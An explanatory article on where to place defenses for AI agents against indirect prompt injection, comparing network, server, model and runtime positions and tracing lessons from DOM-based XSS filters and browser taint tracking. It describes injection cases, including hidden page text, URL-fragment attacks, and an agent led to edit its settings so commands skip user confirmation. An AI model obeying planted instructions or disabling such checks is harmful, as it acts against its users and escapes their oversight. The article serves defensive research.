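# Where to defend AI agents against manipulated input that network and server filters never see

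## How does untrusted text reach a web page or an AI agent, and where can a defense stand?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model reads material and takes actions through tools, such as clicking, sending or writing files. Much of that material, including web pages, emails, shared documents and product reviews, comes from strangers. If a stranger writes instructions into it, the model may follow them as if the user had given them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In a harmless example, a recipe page contains white text on a white background asking any AI reader to mention penguins, and an assistant then mentions penguins in its summary of the recipe. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), written for Google's Chrome security team, calls indirect prompt injection the primary new threat to browsers that contain an agent.

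According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), an attacker only needs to place content where the agent will look, such as a web page, an email, a document or a database record. The agent often has access to files, passwords and internal services that the attacker could not reach directly. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of attack to the older "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider tricks a privileged program into misusing its authority.

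The usual defense against hostile input is a filter somewhere along its path, but some input takes a path with no filter. The web had this problem long before AI agents did, because browsers don't send one part of a web address to the server.

### What the browser sends and what it keeps

A web address, or URL, has up to five parts. In `https://shop.example/shoes?size=42#reviews`, the scheme (`https`) names the protocol and the authority (`shop.example`) names the server. The path (`/shoes`) and the query (`?size=42`) tell that server which page to return and with what settings. The fragment (`#reviews`) points to a place inside the page. According to *Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)* (Berners-Lee, 2005), the standard for web addresses, the browser splits off the fragment, then contacts the server and sends it the authority, the path and the query. The browser uses the fragment only once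 the page has arrived, for instance to scroll to a heading or to start a video at the tenth second, an example from MDN's *URI fragment*. According to the server test *FRAGMENT-IN-TARGET*, the current rules for HTTP, the protocol that carries the request, provide no place for a fragment.

The designers had reasons for keeping fragments out of requests to the server. Fielding (2002), who wrote several of the early specifications, explained that the meaning of a fragment depends on the type of document. It might identify a heading in a web page or a moment in a video. The browser cannot know the type before it has the document, so it fetches the document first and resolves the fragment afterwards. The fragment may therefore not "traverse the architectural boundary between client and server". Berners-Lee added that a site that never receives fragments cannot forbid other people to link to particular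 passages. He also noted that the browser should make no new request when a link differs from the current page only in its fragment. A single visit in a server log may therefore hide any number of fragments.

Fragments do sometimes reach servers. The blogger Aleksandersen found faulty programs, mostly feed readers and bots, that fail to remove them. Tarreau (2023), who wrote the HAProxy load balancer, complained that the standards bind the sender but give little guidance to a server that receives a fragment anyway. Defenders can't rely on these errors, because ordinary browsers follow the rule. Two other exceptions matter more. Code in the page can read the fragment and send it deliberately. Also, if the link arrived by email, the mail server handled the whole address, including the fragment.

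When a page arrives, the browser turns it into a tree of objects called the Document Object Model, or DOM, and draws the screen from that tree. JavaScript programs that come with the page can read and rewrite the tree while the user looks at it. They can also read the fragment, which was originally used for scrolling. This was everyday practice by 2011, when Microsoft's *URL Fragments and Redirects* described Facebook addresses that sent the server only the site's name and kept the rest in the fragment for JavaScript to handle. If a program turns this input into code, the page has a flaw known as DOM-based cross-site scripting.

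### What an agent does with a page

An agent adds a second reader of untrusted text, the model. The program around the model, here called the runtime, calls it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Suppose a user asks the agent to add a diagram to a project's README file. The runtime assembles a context from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of where the agent may write, the current folder and the user's request. It sends this context to the model provider's server, which arranges it into the final prompt. The model then produces either an answer or a request for a tool call, in this case a command that prints the README. The runtime executes the command, adds the output to the context and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user without requesting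 another tool call.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model emits a structured request, and other software carries it out. A defender can therefore intervene at two points, before text enters the context and before a proposed action takes effect.

Text that enters the context tends to stay there. Codex resends the whole conversation with each call, so a sentence from the README remains in the model's input for many steps, until the runtime replaces the older material with a summary. Each item has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. But the loop doesn't enforce this ranking, so it works only if the model follows it.

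Some tools run outside the user's machine. Anthropic's servers execute some tools, including web search and web fetch, while the customer's application executes others. When the provider's server fetches a page, the content goes from the site to the provider and into the model. The customer's application usually receives the fetched content only after the model has read it.

### Source, sink, sanitization and taint

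Researchers who study AI agents have borrowed web security's terms for following untrusted text through a program. A web page might, for instance, greet visitors by a name it takes from the URL fragment.

- The fragment is a **source**, a place where data that an attacker may control enters the program. Sabino, Cassel and colleagues, in *DOM-XSS Detection via Webpage Interaction Fuzzing and URL Component Synthesis*, also count cookies, the address of the referring page and messages from other sites.
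- The operation that writes the greeting into the page as HTML is a **sink**, an operation that does harm if untrusted data controls it.
- **Sanitization** removes or neutralizes the dangerous parts on the way. Here the page could encode quotation marks and angle brackets, so that any name appears as plain text and cannot begin a script.
- **Taint** is a mark that the browser attaches to the name at the source and copies to whatever the program builds from it. In "Hello, Ana" the last three letters carry the mark and the rest does not.

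A program may sanitize data between source and sink, so a path between them does not by itself prove a vulnerability. Sabino and colleagues therefore count a path from the URL as a potential flaw only if the tainted text reaches the sink unencoded, and then test whether an attacker could exploit it.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) applies these terms to agents. It represents a run as a sequence of steps *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ, where each step *s*ᵢ = ⟨toolᵢ, argsᵢ, resultᵢ⟩ records the tool, its arguments and its result. A source is any tool whose result may contain attacker-controlled content, such as one that reads email. A sink is any tool whose use may have a security-relevant effect, such as one that sends email. A taint label records the source event, its time and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

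The greeting example has no confidence score because the browser copies characters and can track exactly where each came from. In an agent, a language model stands between source and sink, and it may paraphrase the source's content, translate it or only act on it. Cai and colleagues call the influence explicit if the source's content reappears in the output, even reworded, and implicit if it only steers the decision. An agent that reads "lunch on Thursday" and enters a Thursday lunch in the calendar shows explicit influence. If it reads an email saying the office is closed on Friday and books a room for Monday, the influence is implicit, because the email determined the booking but none of its content appears there.

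Sanitization also works differently for an agent. Its runtime can strip invisible text from a page before the model reads it, much as the greeting page encodes its brackets. But the runtime can't find instructions by looking for particular characters, because English has no equivalent of HTML's known set of characters that can start a script.

Terms also vary between fields. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that the same retrieved passage is "evidence" to people who study citation, "context" to people who build retrieval systems and a "taint source" to security researchers.

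### Four places for a defense

Kashyap and colleagues sort agent defenses by the layer that enforces them: prompt, model, application or operating-system kernel. *DefenseComposer* (2026) sorts them by whether they intervene at the model's input, when a tool is used, or on the content a tool returns. For text that slips past filters, the first question is which components ever hold a copy of it, which suggests dividing defenses into network, server, model and runtime. "Server" covers two machines with access to very different information.

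| Place | What it can read | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Network: a firewall or proxy between device and internet | Destinations; also content, if the organization decrypts its traffic | Connections and downloads |
| Site server | Authority, path, query and submitted data; the pages it serves | Requests it receives; content it publishes |
| Model provider's server | The context of every call | The call, or the model's reply |
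| Model, with any classifier beside it | The context | The proposal of a harmful action |
| Runtime | Material on its way into the context; proposed actions | Both, for tools that it runs itself |

A site's server can clean up visitors' reviews before publishing them, but only an honest site will do this, and no site can filter a URL fragment, because browsers don't send fragments to the server. A model can ignore an injection it recognizes. If the model fails to ignore one, Kashyap and colleagues point out, defenses at the prompt or model level have no further control over what happens on the machine.

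The runtime is the best of the four positions, but it doesn't cover everything. The sandbox that Bolin describes confines only Codex's shell tool. Tools that users connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, need their own safeguards. An agent may also be able to switch off a check inside its own program. Kashyap and colleagues cite a 2025 vulnerability in GitHub Copilot, in which injected text led the agent to change a settings file so that commands no longer needed the user's confirmation. Their system, Argus, runs below the agent's program, in the Linux kernel, and checks the operations that a process requests from the operating system. This makes it harder for the agent to tamper with, but Argus cannot inspect what happens inside a tool that runs on someone else's server.

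Where a defense runs also affects delay and privacy. *The Cognitive Firewall* (Lan and Kaul, 2026) splits its checks between the user's device and the cloud, because cloud analysis adds delay and raises privacy concerns. The local filter took about 0.02 milliseconds, but in a test of 1,000 adversarial samples, defenses on the device alone missed 86.9% of the attacks that worked through meaning rather than visual presentation. This was probably due more to the simplicity of the local checks than to where they ran. A device that can run a capable model could do better, but it would need more time and memory.

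### Monitoring, sanitizing and blocking

When people say that a defense "catches" an attack, they can mean that it records the attack, removes the malicious input, or blocks the resulting action. Suppose an email contains a hidden request to forward the user's calendar. A monitor records that the agent read the email and then forwarded the calendar. A sanitizer deletes the hidden request before the model reads the email, and a blocker refuses to forward the calendar. All three might report a detection, but the monitor doesn't stop the calendar from reaching a stranger.

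The system of Cai and colleagues is a monitor in this sense because it reconstructs from the logs, after the run, which source influenced which sink. This helps with finding a leak and repairing the agent, but it does not undo any damage. Other tools produce a verdict while the agent is still running. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) explains that the runtime must still convert that verdict into blocking, steering or sanitization before side effects occur. A detector's accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the protection it gives, and a deployment reaches that limit only if something acts on every alarm in time.

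Kashyap and colleagues note that some defenses act too late, stopping an operation after part of its effect has already reached the outside world. Argus holds the operation before it completes, ends only the offending process and tells the agent to find another way. Blocking may still miss some attacks. In tests with four models, Argus's defense success rate ranged from 61.1% to 100%, depending on the model, while the agents kept at least 96.8% of their usefulness on the task.

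### Three meanings of "never crosses the network"

Writers use "never crosses the network" to describe three different situations, and whether a network or server filter can help with hidden input depends on which one they mean.

A filter may never see a piece of text because the text never reaches the site's server, as with a URL fragment. The web's experience since 2005 is mainly with this case. If a browser assistant copies the full address into its context, the fragment leaves the device in the call to the model provider. HashJack, a published attack on such assistants, exploited this. The site's own filters can't catch the text, but the provider's server can read all of it.

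The phrase may also mean that the text crosses the user's network only inside an encrypted call to the model provider. This happens when a coding agent opens a local document. The company firewall can detect the connection to the provider, but it cannot read the content unless the company decrypts its traffic. Even decryption does not expose everything. Bolin explains that when a Codex conversation grows too long, the provider returns a condensed version that includes an encrypted item. Neither a proxy that decrypts the connection nor the runtime that sends the item back with the next call can read whatever the item preserves of an earlier page.

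In the strictest case, the text never leaves the device. Codex lets users choose the address it sends model calls to, so a model on the same computer can answer them. The agent can then read a local file and act on it without sending a copy to another machine. Only the model, the runtime and the operating system can examine the input. If the agent then tries to send an email or contact an unfamiliar site, a firewall can still block the connection, even though it had no access to the instruction.

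## Why did filters on servers, on networks and in browsers miss DOM-based cross-site scripting?

Cross-site scripting, or XSS, runs an attacker's JavaScript in a visitor's browser with the privileges of the site the visitor is using. The script can post messages in the visitor's name or copy a password as the visitor types it. Until 2005, security researchers sorted these attacks into two kinds. In a reflected attack, the victim follows a link that contains the script, and the server copies the script into the page it sends back. In a stored attack, the server keeps the script, for instance in a forum post, and delivers it to everyone who opens the post. In both kinds, the script passes through the server, so a filter there can catch it on the way in or out.

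Klein (2005), in *DOM Based Cross Site Scripting or XSS of the Third Kind*, described attacks that don't depend on this round trip. When the Web Application Security Consortium published the paper that July, Auger (2005), in *WASC-Articles*, introduced the subject as a "little known variant" that attacks the user's browser without sending malicious content to the server. Klein cited flaws that others had already reported in two Microsoft server products and in the bug tracker Bugzilla, and he did not claim to have invented the technique. His contribution was to notice that these flaws formed a distinct class, and that almost all the defenses then under discussion assumed the data took a path that it did not.

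Klein's example is a welcome page that works like the greeting page described earlier, except that the name may be in either the query or the fragment. The server sends every visitor the same fixed file. If an attacker replaces the name with a script, the browser runs it in both cases. The server receives the script if it is in the query, but if it is in the fragment, the server receives only an ordinary request for the welcome page.

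### What each filter could read

A web application firewall inspects requests to a site and refuses those that look like attacks. When an attack is in the URL fragment, the request contains nothing to refuse, and this is still true with current products. AWS (2025) added a feature that lets customers write firewall rules for the fragment, but notes in its announcement that the fragment "is not typically sent to the server". These rules can only work on requests from faulty feed readers and bots that send fragments by mistake.

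Klein also explained why a server filter may fail even when it receives the script. The browser keeps its own copy of the address, and the page's JavaScript reads that copy. A server that deletes or encodes the suspicious characters changes only the copy in the request. To protect the visitor, it must refuse the request or return an error message instead of the page. In two of the older flaws, the script traveled in the user-name part of the address, which the browser sends in encoded form. A network intrusion detection system would have had to decode that part to find the script.

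Server-side taint analysis tracks data from the request through the server's program into the finished page. It works well for reflected XSS, where the server's program copies the data into the page. No server program handles the name in Klein's welcome page, so the analysis has nothing to track. Automatic vulnerability scanners sent test strings to a site and searched the response for them, so they could also miss vulnerable JavaScript.

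Servers may also have no logs that would reveal an attack, according to *Riding out DOMsday* (2018), a study of DOM-based XSS on the public web. A site owner who searches the logs after a complaint may therefore find only normal visits.

Two of Klein's three recommended defenses concern the page's own code. He advised developers to let the server build any content that depends on the address where possible, so that ordinary server defenses apply to the data. Where JavaScript has to build it, he advised them to review and harden the code. Klein listed what researchers would now call sources, such as the address and the referrer, and sinks, such as writing HTML, redirecting the browser or running text as code. His repaired welcome page writes the name only if it consists of letters and digits. He suggested that a shared library could provide such checks, but warned that attackers can read them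 because the browser receives the code.

The remaining recommendation was a very strict filter at the server. For the welcome page, it would let the server send the page only if the request contained a "name" parameter with acceptable content and nothing else. The server cannot read a name that an attacker has moved behind the # sign, but it can detect that the query is empty and withhold the page. Klein conceded that even this policy would not stop every attack. The filter also requires someone to describe the legitimate requests for every page on the site.

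### Storage, messages and other sources

JavaScript can read many inputs besides the fragment, and the site's server receives only some of them.

| Source | Does the site's server receive it? |
|---|---|
| Query | Yes |
| Cookies | Yes, with each request to a matching site |
| Referrer (the address of the previous page) | Usually, unless the browser or a device on the way removes it |
| Fragment | Only if code in the page sends it |
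| Local Storage (data that a site keeps in the browser) | Only if code in the page sends it |
| Messages from other windows | Only if code in the page sends them |

An attack can last across visits if a page saves a value and later writes it into the page or runs it as code. An attacker who changes the value once then has a script that runs on every later visit. *Don't Trust The Locals*, a 2019 paper by Steffens, Rossow and colleagues, calls this persistent client-side XSS. It describes a cautious visitor who uses a café's open Wi-Fi but does not log in to anything there. The network's owner can still plant a script in the browser's storage, and the script can record the visitor's password at home a few days later.

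To find out how common the flaw was, they crawled the 5,000 most popular domains with a modified browser that tracked data from cookies and Local Storage. On 1,946 of these domains, stored data reached a sink. The crawler then opened the pages with suspicious flows, replaced the stored value with a test script and reloaded. The test script ran on 418 domains, or 8% of those crawled and 21% of those where stored data reached a sink.

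These figures assume that the attacker can already write to the victim's storage. An attacker who controlled an unencrypted network connection could have done so on 293 of the 418 domains, and one who had only a malicious website could have on at least 65. The crawler didn't log in to any site, so the true numbers were probably higher.

The same study provides some evidence that web application firewalls helped when the browser sent the malicious data to the server. Among domains where unencoded data reached a sink that runs JavaScript, the test succeeded on 15% of those that used cookies and 28% of those that used Local Storage. Browsers send cookies to the server but not Local Storage, and when the researchers looked at a sample of the failed cookie tests, they often found error pages from firewalls, but they did not count them. Cookies also cannot hold some characters that the test scripts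 needed, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to the firewalls.

Evidence is also harder to find afterward. When attackers used stored XSS to break into the Ubuntu forums in 2013, the script remained in the forum's database, where investigators could recover it. A script in a visitor's Local Storage leaves no copy in any central database. Looking for code in storage would not easily have revealed an attack either, because 90 of the sites kept JavaScript there on purpose, mostly to load libraries faster.

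### The first filters in the browser

The browser holds the complete address and the finished page, so it seems a better place for a filter. Several browser filters appeared from 2007 on, but their designers mainly targeted reflected XSS.

NoScript, an add-on for Firefox, searched outgoing requests for text patterns typical of attacks and removed whatever matched. Harmless requests sometimes matched too, so NoScript asked users whether to repeat the request without the filter. *Precise client-side protection against DOM-based Cross-Site Scripting* (Stock, Lekies and colleagues, 2014) argues that asking users is reasonable for the security-minded people who install NoScript, but not for a general browser, because most people do not respond well to such warnings.

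Microsoft tried to reduce the false alarms in Internet Explorer 8. Its filter also searched outgoing requests for suspicious patterns, but acted only if the suspicious text came back in the server's response. According to *IE 8 XSS Filter Architecture / Implementation* (2008), Microsoft aimed to mitigate reflected XSS without "breaking the web". Microsoft's David Ross, quoted by Stock and colleagues, wrote that the filter "is not, and will never be, an XSS panacea". Klein recalled in *Ruminations on Microsoft's IE8 XSS Filter* (2008) that the company had invited him to review the design. The filter could do little about his welcome page, because the server's response contains no copy of the script.

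*Regular Expressions Considered Harmful in Client-Side XSS Filters* (Bates, Barth and Jackson, 2010) found that browser filters had trouble even with reflected XSS, because they examined a page before the browser had interpreted it. The same characters can start a script in one part of a page and be plain text in another, such as a text box. To tell the difference, a filter that reads the raw page must imitate the browser's HTML parser. A filter called noXSS did this in detail and made pages load 14% more slowly. Matching text patterns was faster but less accurate. Internet Explorer's filter, for example, flagged scripts inside text boxes, which the browser would never have run. To limit such errors, Microsoft switched the filter off for requests from a site to itself, which gave attackers a way around it.

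A filter could even introduce a vulnerability into a site that had none. If a link contained a copy of a site's protective code, Internet Explorer's filter treated that code as an injection and disabled it. Bates and colleagues used this to let a small third-party program on Facebook escape its assigned area and display a fake login page. Google, YouTube and Blogger had turned the filter off for their pages, preferring to rely on their own defenses.

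### How the XSS Auditor compared a request with a page

Bates and colleagues built a replacement, the XSS Auditor, and placed it between the HTML parser and the JavaScript engine. By that point the parser has already determined which parts of the page are scripts, so the filter doesn't need to imitate it. Chrome included the Auditor from version 4 in 2010. When Stock and colleagues studied it, it worked roughly as follows:

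1. When a new page began to load, the Auditor decoded the page's address and any form data that the browser had sent.
2. It searched them for four characters: the single and double quotation marks and the two angle brackets. If it found none of these, it did no further checks on that page, which saved time.
3. Otherwise, it examined each piece of the page as the parser produced it. It picked out the parts that could run code, such as scripts, code attached to a mouse click and the addresses of external scripts.
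4. It searched the decoded request for the text of each such part.
5. If it found a match, it treated the part as an injection and replaced it with an empty or harmless value before the JavaScript engine could run it.

Suppose a shop's results page repeats the visitor's search term, and an attacker's link contains a script in place of the term. The server copies the script into the page. The parser recognizes it as a script, and the Auditor finds the same text in the request and removes the script from the page.

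The Auditor caused no measurable slowdown. Bates and colleagues also sorted 145 live reflected vulnerabilities from a public database by type and found that 96.5% were of a type the filter was designed to stop. They did not try to attack the filter through each one, so the figure describes only its intended scope.

### Unwatched sinks and inexact matching

The Auditor ran in the browser, so it could search the whole address, including the fragment, and stop some DOM-based attacks that no server filter could have detected. Stock and colleagues found two general reasons why it missed most of the others.

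The Auditor missed some attacks because it checked only text that passed through the HTML parser. JavaScript can run text as code without the parser, for example with the function `eval`, and the Auditor never received that text. Early versions did check HTML that a program inserted into a page already on the screen, but Google disabled this check because it slowed down some applications. The Auditor also searched only the current request, not messages from other windows, the referrer or data stored during earlier visits.

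The other reason was that matching text is only an approximate way to find out where data came from. Websites usually combine a visitor's input with fixed text before writing it into a page, so the finished script may contain words that were never in the request. Earlier work by the same group had found that a call to a dangerous function contained, on average, three pieces of text that an attacker might control. Some sites also decode or reformat the input first. In these cases the Auditor could fail to find the finished script in the request, even though the attacker had supplied the harmful part.

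The researchers tested the Auditor on 1,602 real DOM-based vulnerabilities from 958 domains. They had found these with a taint-tracking browser, which recorded exactly where each input ended up in the page. A program used this information to generate an attack for each vulnerability. The attacks got past the Auditor for 73% of the vulnerabilities and on 81% of the domains.

Few real attackers would have such a precise record of a site's data flows, so the test represents a well-informed attacker. But the remaining 27% were not necessarily safe, because the program tried only the weaknesses that the researchers had identified and did not generate attacks through stored data.

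The design page for Chromium's filter, the *XSS Auditor*, states that it "does not attempt to mitigate Stored or DOM-based XSS attacks" and that nobody needs to report such cases. Bates and colleagues had set the same limit in 2010 and had also excluded attacks that combine several inputs. Stock and colleagues acknowledged that the Auditor was meant to stop reflected XSS, so their result cannot show how well it did that. They suspected that inexact matching would let some reflected attacks through as well, but left this for later research.

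The 73% figure is still a useful measure of how exposed Chrome's users were, because Chrome had no other defense against DOM-based XSS at the time. It also shows how a method can fail outside the conditions that justified it. In a reflected attack, the browser cannot observe the server copying the data, so comparing the request with the response is a reasonable substitute. In a DOM-based attack, the data moves from source to sink inside the browser, which could follow it directly. Stock and colleagues proposed a filter that did this.

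### Why Chrome and WebKit removed the Auditor

When the Auditor found a match, it could remove the suspicious script or block the whole page, but both responses caused problems. Chrome at first removed the script and let the rest of the page run. Attackers could therefore make the filter disable a site's own security code, as they had in Internet Explorer. From version 57, Chrome blocked the whole page by default. A malicious site could then load another site's page in a frame, guess at some of the content it had no right to read, and check the guess by detecting whether the Auditor blocked the page.

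Chrome later went back to removing scripts. In *Chrome switching the XSSAuditor to filter mode re-enables old attack*, Braun objected that this brought back the earlier problem and argued that Chrome should drop the Auditor. Microsoft had already announced that it would remove its own filter from Edge. According to Braun, Google's security team had also suggested retiring the Auditor, but Chrome's security team had rejected the idea.

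In July 2019, *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (Sepez, 2019) proposed removing Chrome's XSS Auditor because "bypasses abound", it stopped some legitimate sites from working, and it leaked information between sites in ways that had proved difficult to fix. Sepez also wrote that once the Auditor had detected something, there was "nothing good to do". In the discussion that followed, Eric Lawrence explained that a match might be a real attack, a coincidence or a false alarm deliberately caused by an attacker, and the Auditor could not tell which. Chrome disabled the Auditor that August and removed the code in version 78.

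Sepez's notice said that other browsers did not support the Auditor, but WebKit, Safari's engine, kept it for two more years. In September 2021, Fulgham (2021) announced in *Intent to Remove* that WebKit would remove it too. He called it "a great idea in its day" but wrote that the work of maintaining it far outweighed its "small (perhaps nonexistent) benefit".

Moving the filter to the client gave it access to the fragment, which server filters had lacked, but this was not sufficient because the Auditor could still only infer a script's origin from matching text. A client-side filter against DOM-based XSS would have to cover every operation that can turn text into code and reliably track where the text came from.

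## How well did taint tracking in the browser work?

A browser with taint tracking follows marked text from its source and checks for the mark at each sink, which avoids the XSS Auditor's guesswork about where a script came from. Researchers have built such browsers to find vulnerable websites and to protect people while they browse. Taint tracking became the leading method for finding DOM-based XSS. It also did well as protection in tests, but no mainstream browser appears to have shipped it as a defense against XSS.

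### Early versions tracked private data

Netscape Navigator 3.0, a widely used browser of the 1990s, already had a form of taint tracking for a different purpose, which was to mark private data such as the user's session history. According to Netscape's reference page *taint*, scripts could not send marked values to any server without the user's permission. The feature was experimental, and users had to switch it on. The programming handbook *JavaScript* describes it as much stronger in theory than the existing restrictions, but confusing. Netscape removed it in version 4.0. JavaScript kept a function that checks whether tainting is on, but according to CodeProject's *NavigatorID.taintEnabled()*, it now always returns false and remains only to support very old scripts.

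*Cross-Site Scripting Prevention with Dynamic Data Tainting and Static Analysis* (Vogt, Nentwich and colleagues, 2007) used the same idea against XSS. Its modified version of Firefox marked cookies, form contents, the page's address and other data that an attacker might want. If a script tried to send marked data to a different domain, the browser asked the user for permission, no matter how the script had got into the page. But the browser would not have stopped a script that did harm without sending anything to another domain, for example by posting a message on the site in the visitor's name.

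An attacker can write an injected script that reproduces marked data without the marks. The script might read a marked cookie letter by letter and, for each letter it recognizes, add an unmarked letter of its own to a new text. The new text matches the cookie, although the script has copied no character from it. Vogt and colleagues therefore marked everything that a script assigned inside a branch that depended on marked data. A script can also learn something from a branch that did not run, because the variables it would have changed keep their old values. The browser therefore scanned the code of both branches and marked every variable that either could change.

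Marking this much data triggered warnings on 8.58% of the 1,033,000 pages a crawler visited. Most warnings were about data sent to companies that count visitors or track them across sites. Fixed rules for the 30 most common recipients would have reduced the share of pages with warnings to 1.35%, and protecting only cookies would have reduced it to about 0.5%. These were real transfers, but the site owners had agreed to them and they were not attacks. The researchers argued that the warnings still helped users protect their privacy. As a defense against XSS, though, the warnings had the same weakness as NoScript's prompts.

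*Towards Precise and Efficient Information Flow Control in Web Browsers* later argued that browsers were unlikely to adopt earlier designs of this kind. A one-bit taint mark causes many false alarms on sites that load content from several domains. Vogt's code is still online as *NoMoXSS*, with a warning that it offers no extra security because it is based on such an old version of Firefox.

### One mark for every character

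To detect DOM-based XSS, a browser has to mark text that an attacker may have supplied, rather than data that an attacker may want to steal. It also needs finer marks that can separate parts of the same text. If a greeting contains a visitor's name, for example, the browser has to mark the name but not the site's own words around it.

Lekies, Stock and Johns (2013), in *25 Million Flows Later*, built taint tracking into Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome. Their browser stored an extra byte for every character of a string. Four bits of that byte identified which of 14 sources the character came from, such as the URL fragment or the referrer. A value of zero meant the character was harmless. Three more bits recorded whether the page had applied any of JavaScript's three built-in functions for encoding special characters.

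Suppose a visitor opens a welcome page whose address ends in `#Ana`. In the table, F means a character came from the fragment, and a dot means it has no mark.

| What the page's script does | Text | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the fragment | `#Ana` | `FFFF` |
| Cuts off the # sign | `Ana` | `FFF` |
| Puts a greeting in front | `Hello, Ana` | `·······FFF` |
| Stores the greeting in the DOM and reads it back later | `Hello, Ana` | `·······FFF` |
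| Adds tags for bold type and writes the result into the page as HTML | `<b>Hello, Ana</b>` | `··········FFF····` |

Cutting and joining text are ordinary string operations. The researchers changed each of them so that every character kept its own mark.

Storing the greeting in the DOM takes more work because two parts of the browser are involved. V8, the JavaScript engine, runs the script, while WebKit, which Chromium then used to build and display pages, manages the DOM. The two keep strings in different formats, so the browser converts text whenever it passes from one to the other. The researchers changed the conversion to carry the marks across. Otherwise a script could have removed the marks from any text by putting it into the page and reading it back. They also changed the HTML parser to keep the marks when it split text into tags and attributes.

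When the script writes the HTML, the browser checks the marks, finds that characters 11 to 13 came from the fragment, and reports the source, the sink and the line of code responsible. The report means that a stranger who chooses the fragment also chooses part of the page's HTML, even if the text is harmless, as the name "Ana" is here.

Because some bits record encoding, the marks can reveal more than the text itself. If the script had encoded the name before using it, the name would still have been "Ana", because ordinary letters need no encoding, but its marks would have changed. If the fragment is source number 2, for instance, the byte for each letter might change from `00000010` to `00010010`. This change would show that the page would also have encoded a quotation mark in the same position. A filter that compares strings, as the Auditor did, cannot detect this from a harmless visit.

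The marks can be lost. The taint-tracking browser built for *Riding out DOMsday* used a similar design and attached marks only to strings, so they disappear if a program converts text to a number and back. A page with its own decoding routine could lose them this way by accident.

### From 24 million flows to 6,167 vulnerabilities

Lekies and colleagues used their browser to crawl the 5,000 most popular websites. The crawl covered each site's home page and the same-site pages it linked to, 504,275 pages in total. The browser recorded about 24.5 million flows from a source to a sink. More than 10 million of these only carried data from one cookie into another, so the researchers narrowed the list before testing.

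| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| All recorded flows | 24,474,306 |
| The sink can run code directly | 4,948,264 |
| An attacker can set the source directly, for example through a link | 1,825,598 |
| The page did not apply a suitable built-in encoding | 313,794 |
| Separate tests, after removing duplicates | 181,238 |
| Tests in which the inserted code ran | 69,987 |
| Distinct vulnerabilities on the 5,000 sites | 6,167 |

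For each remaining flow, a program used the marks to find where in the page the attacker's text would land and generated a test to fit that position. It opened the page with the test in the address and recorded a vulnerability only if the test code ran. About 39% of the tests succeeded. A test could fail because the page had its own filter or because the server returned a different page when the address changed.

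The 6,167 vulnerabilities were on 480 sites, or 9.6% of those tested, including the sites of banks, governments and two antivirus makers. Code had actually run in each case, so the results were hard to dismiss as theoretical. Until then, many people had regarded DOM-based XSS as a minor problem.

The figure is probably too low. The researchers did not test flows from cookies, browser storage or messages between windows, although they found several exploitable cases by hand. The crawler also did not follow links deeper into sites. However, a small number of the vulnerabilities worked only in Internet Explorer 10, because Chromium automatically encoded the parts of the address that they used. In Chromium alone, 432 sites were vulnerable.

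### Better tests and a comparison with static analysis

*Riding out DOMsday* showed how much the result depended on the tests. Its researchers crawled the 10,000 most popular sites in 2017, visiting fewer pages on each than Lekies and colleagues had. The earlier tests always added the test text at the end of the address, but many scripts read a named value from the middle. The new method used the marks, which show which characters of the address reach the sink, to put the test text where the script would read it.

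On the same data, the old method confirmed 1,754 distinct vulnerabilities, and the two methods together confirmed 3,219, or 83% more. The researchers picked 40 of these at random and exploited every one by hand. But one domain accounted for 1,987 of the 3,219, so the increase does not mean that 83% more sites were vulnerable.

Bensalim, Klein and colleagues (2021), in *Talking About My Generation*, used a browser based on Firefox that marked each character and also recorded every operation on the text and where in the code it happened. Their program could therefore reconstruct how a piece of the address had reached the sink and replace exactly that piece. They crawled the 100,000 most popular sites and found 15,710 potentially insecure flows from the address into the page's HTML. Tests succeeded for 7,199 of them (46%), on 711 domains. This success rate was almost twice that of either earlier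 method on the same sites. The test browser left the address unencoded, as older browsers such as Internet Explorer did, so some of these attacks would probably fail in a current browser.

Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, is the main alternative. It is easier for developers to use, because they can run it automatically on every new version of their code. *Riding out DOMsday* tested three free or inexpensive static tools on 50 of its confirmed vulnerabilities. Burp Suite found 10% of them, ScanJS found 8%, and esflow found none.

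Static tools have particular difficulty with JavaScript because its programs often generate more code while they run. The tools also lost track of data that passed through several functions or through a larger object. A taint-tracking browser avoids these problems because it follows the data as the program runs.

The comparison somewhat favored taint tracking, which had selected all 50 cases. Burp Suite also reported vulnerabilities that the taint-tracking browser had not found, and a sample of 20 of its reports contained no false alarms. A taint-tracking browser can report only code that runs during the visit. The researchers could not reproduce one vulnerability until they realized that the code ran only on screens wider than 1,024 pixels. Their crawler also didn't log in, fill in forms or click on anything. The researchers concluded that site owners may need both methods, and suspected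 that both miss many vulnerabilities.

### A filter that allows data but not code

Mistakes and delays do less harm in a detector than in a filter. If a detector reports a harmless flow, a later test will show that it is harmless, and if the detector is slow, the crawl takes longer. A filter has to work while someone waits for the page, and an error either breaks the page or lets the attack through.

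In 2014, Stock and colleagues turned the detector into a filter that looked at what marked text became when it reached a sink. The filter could not block every page where marked text reached a sink, because a great many harmless pages pass part of their own address to one.

A JavaScript engine splits code into tokens before running it. Some tokens are commands, names or punctuation. Others are literals, which are fixed values such as a number or quoted text. The filter allowed marked characters to form only literals.

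Suppose the welcome page builds the command `greet("Ana")` and runs it. The marked letters are inside a text literal, so the filter allows the command. If the fragment instead closed the quotation marks early and added another command, the marked characters would form other kinds of tokens, and the filter would stop the code before any of it ran. The filter works regardless of the surrounding text or any reformatting that preserves the marks, the conditions in which the Auditor's string matching had failed.

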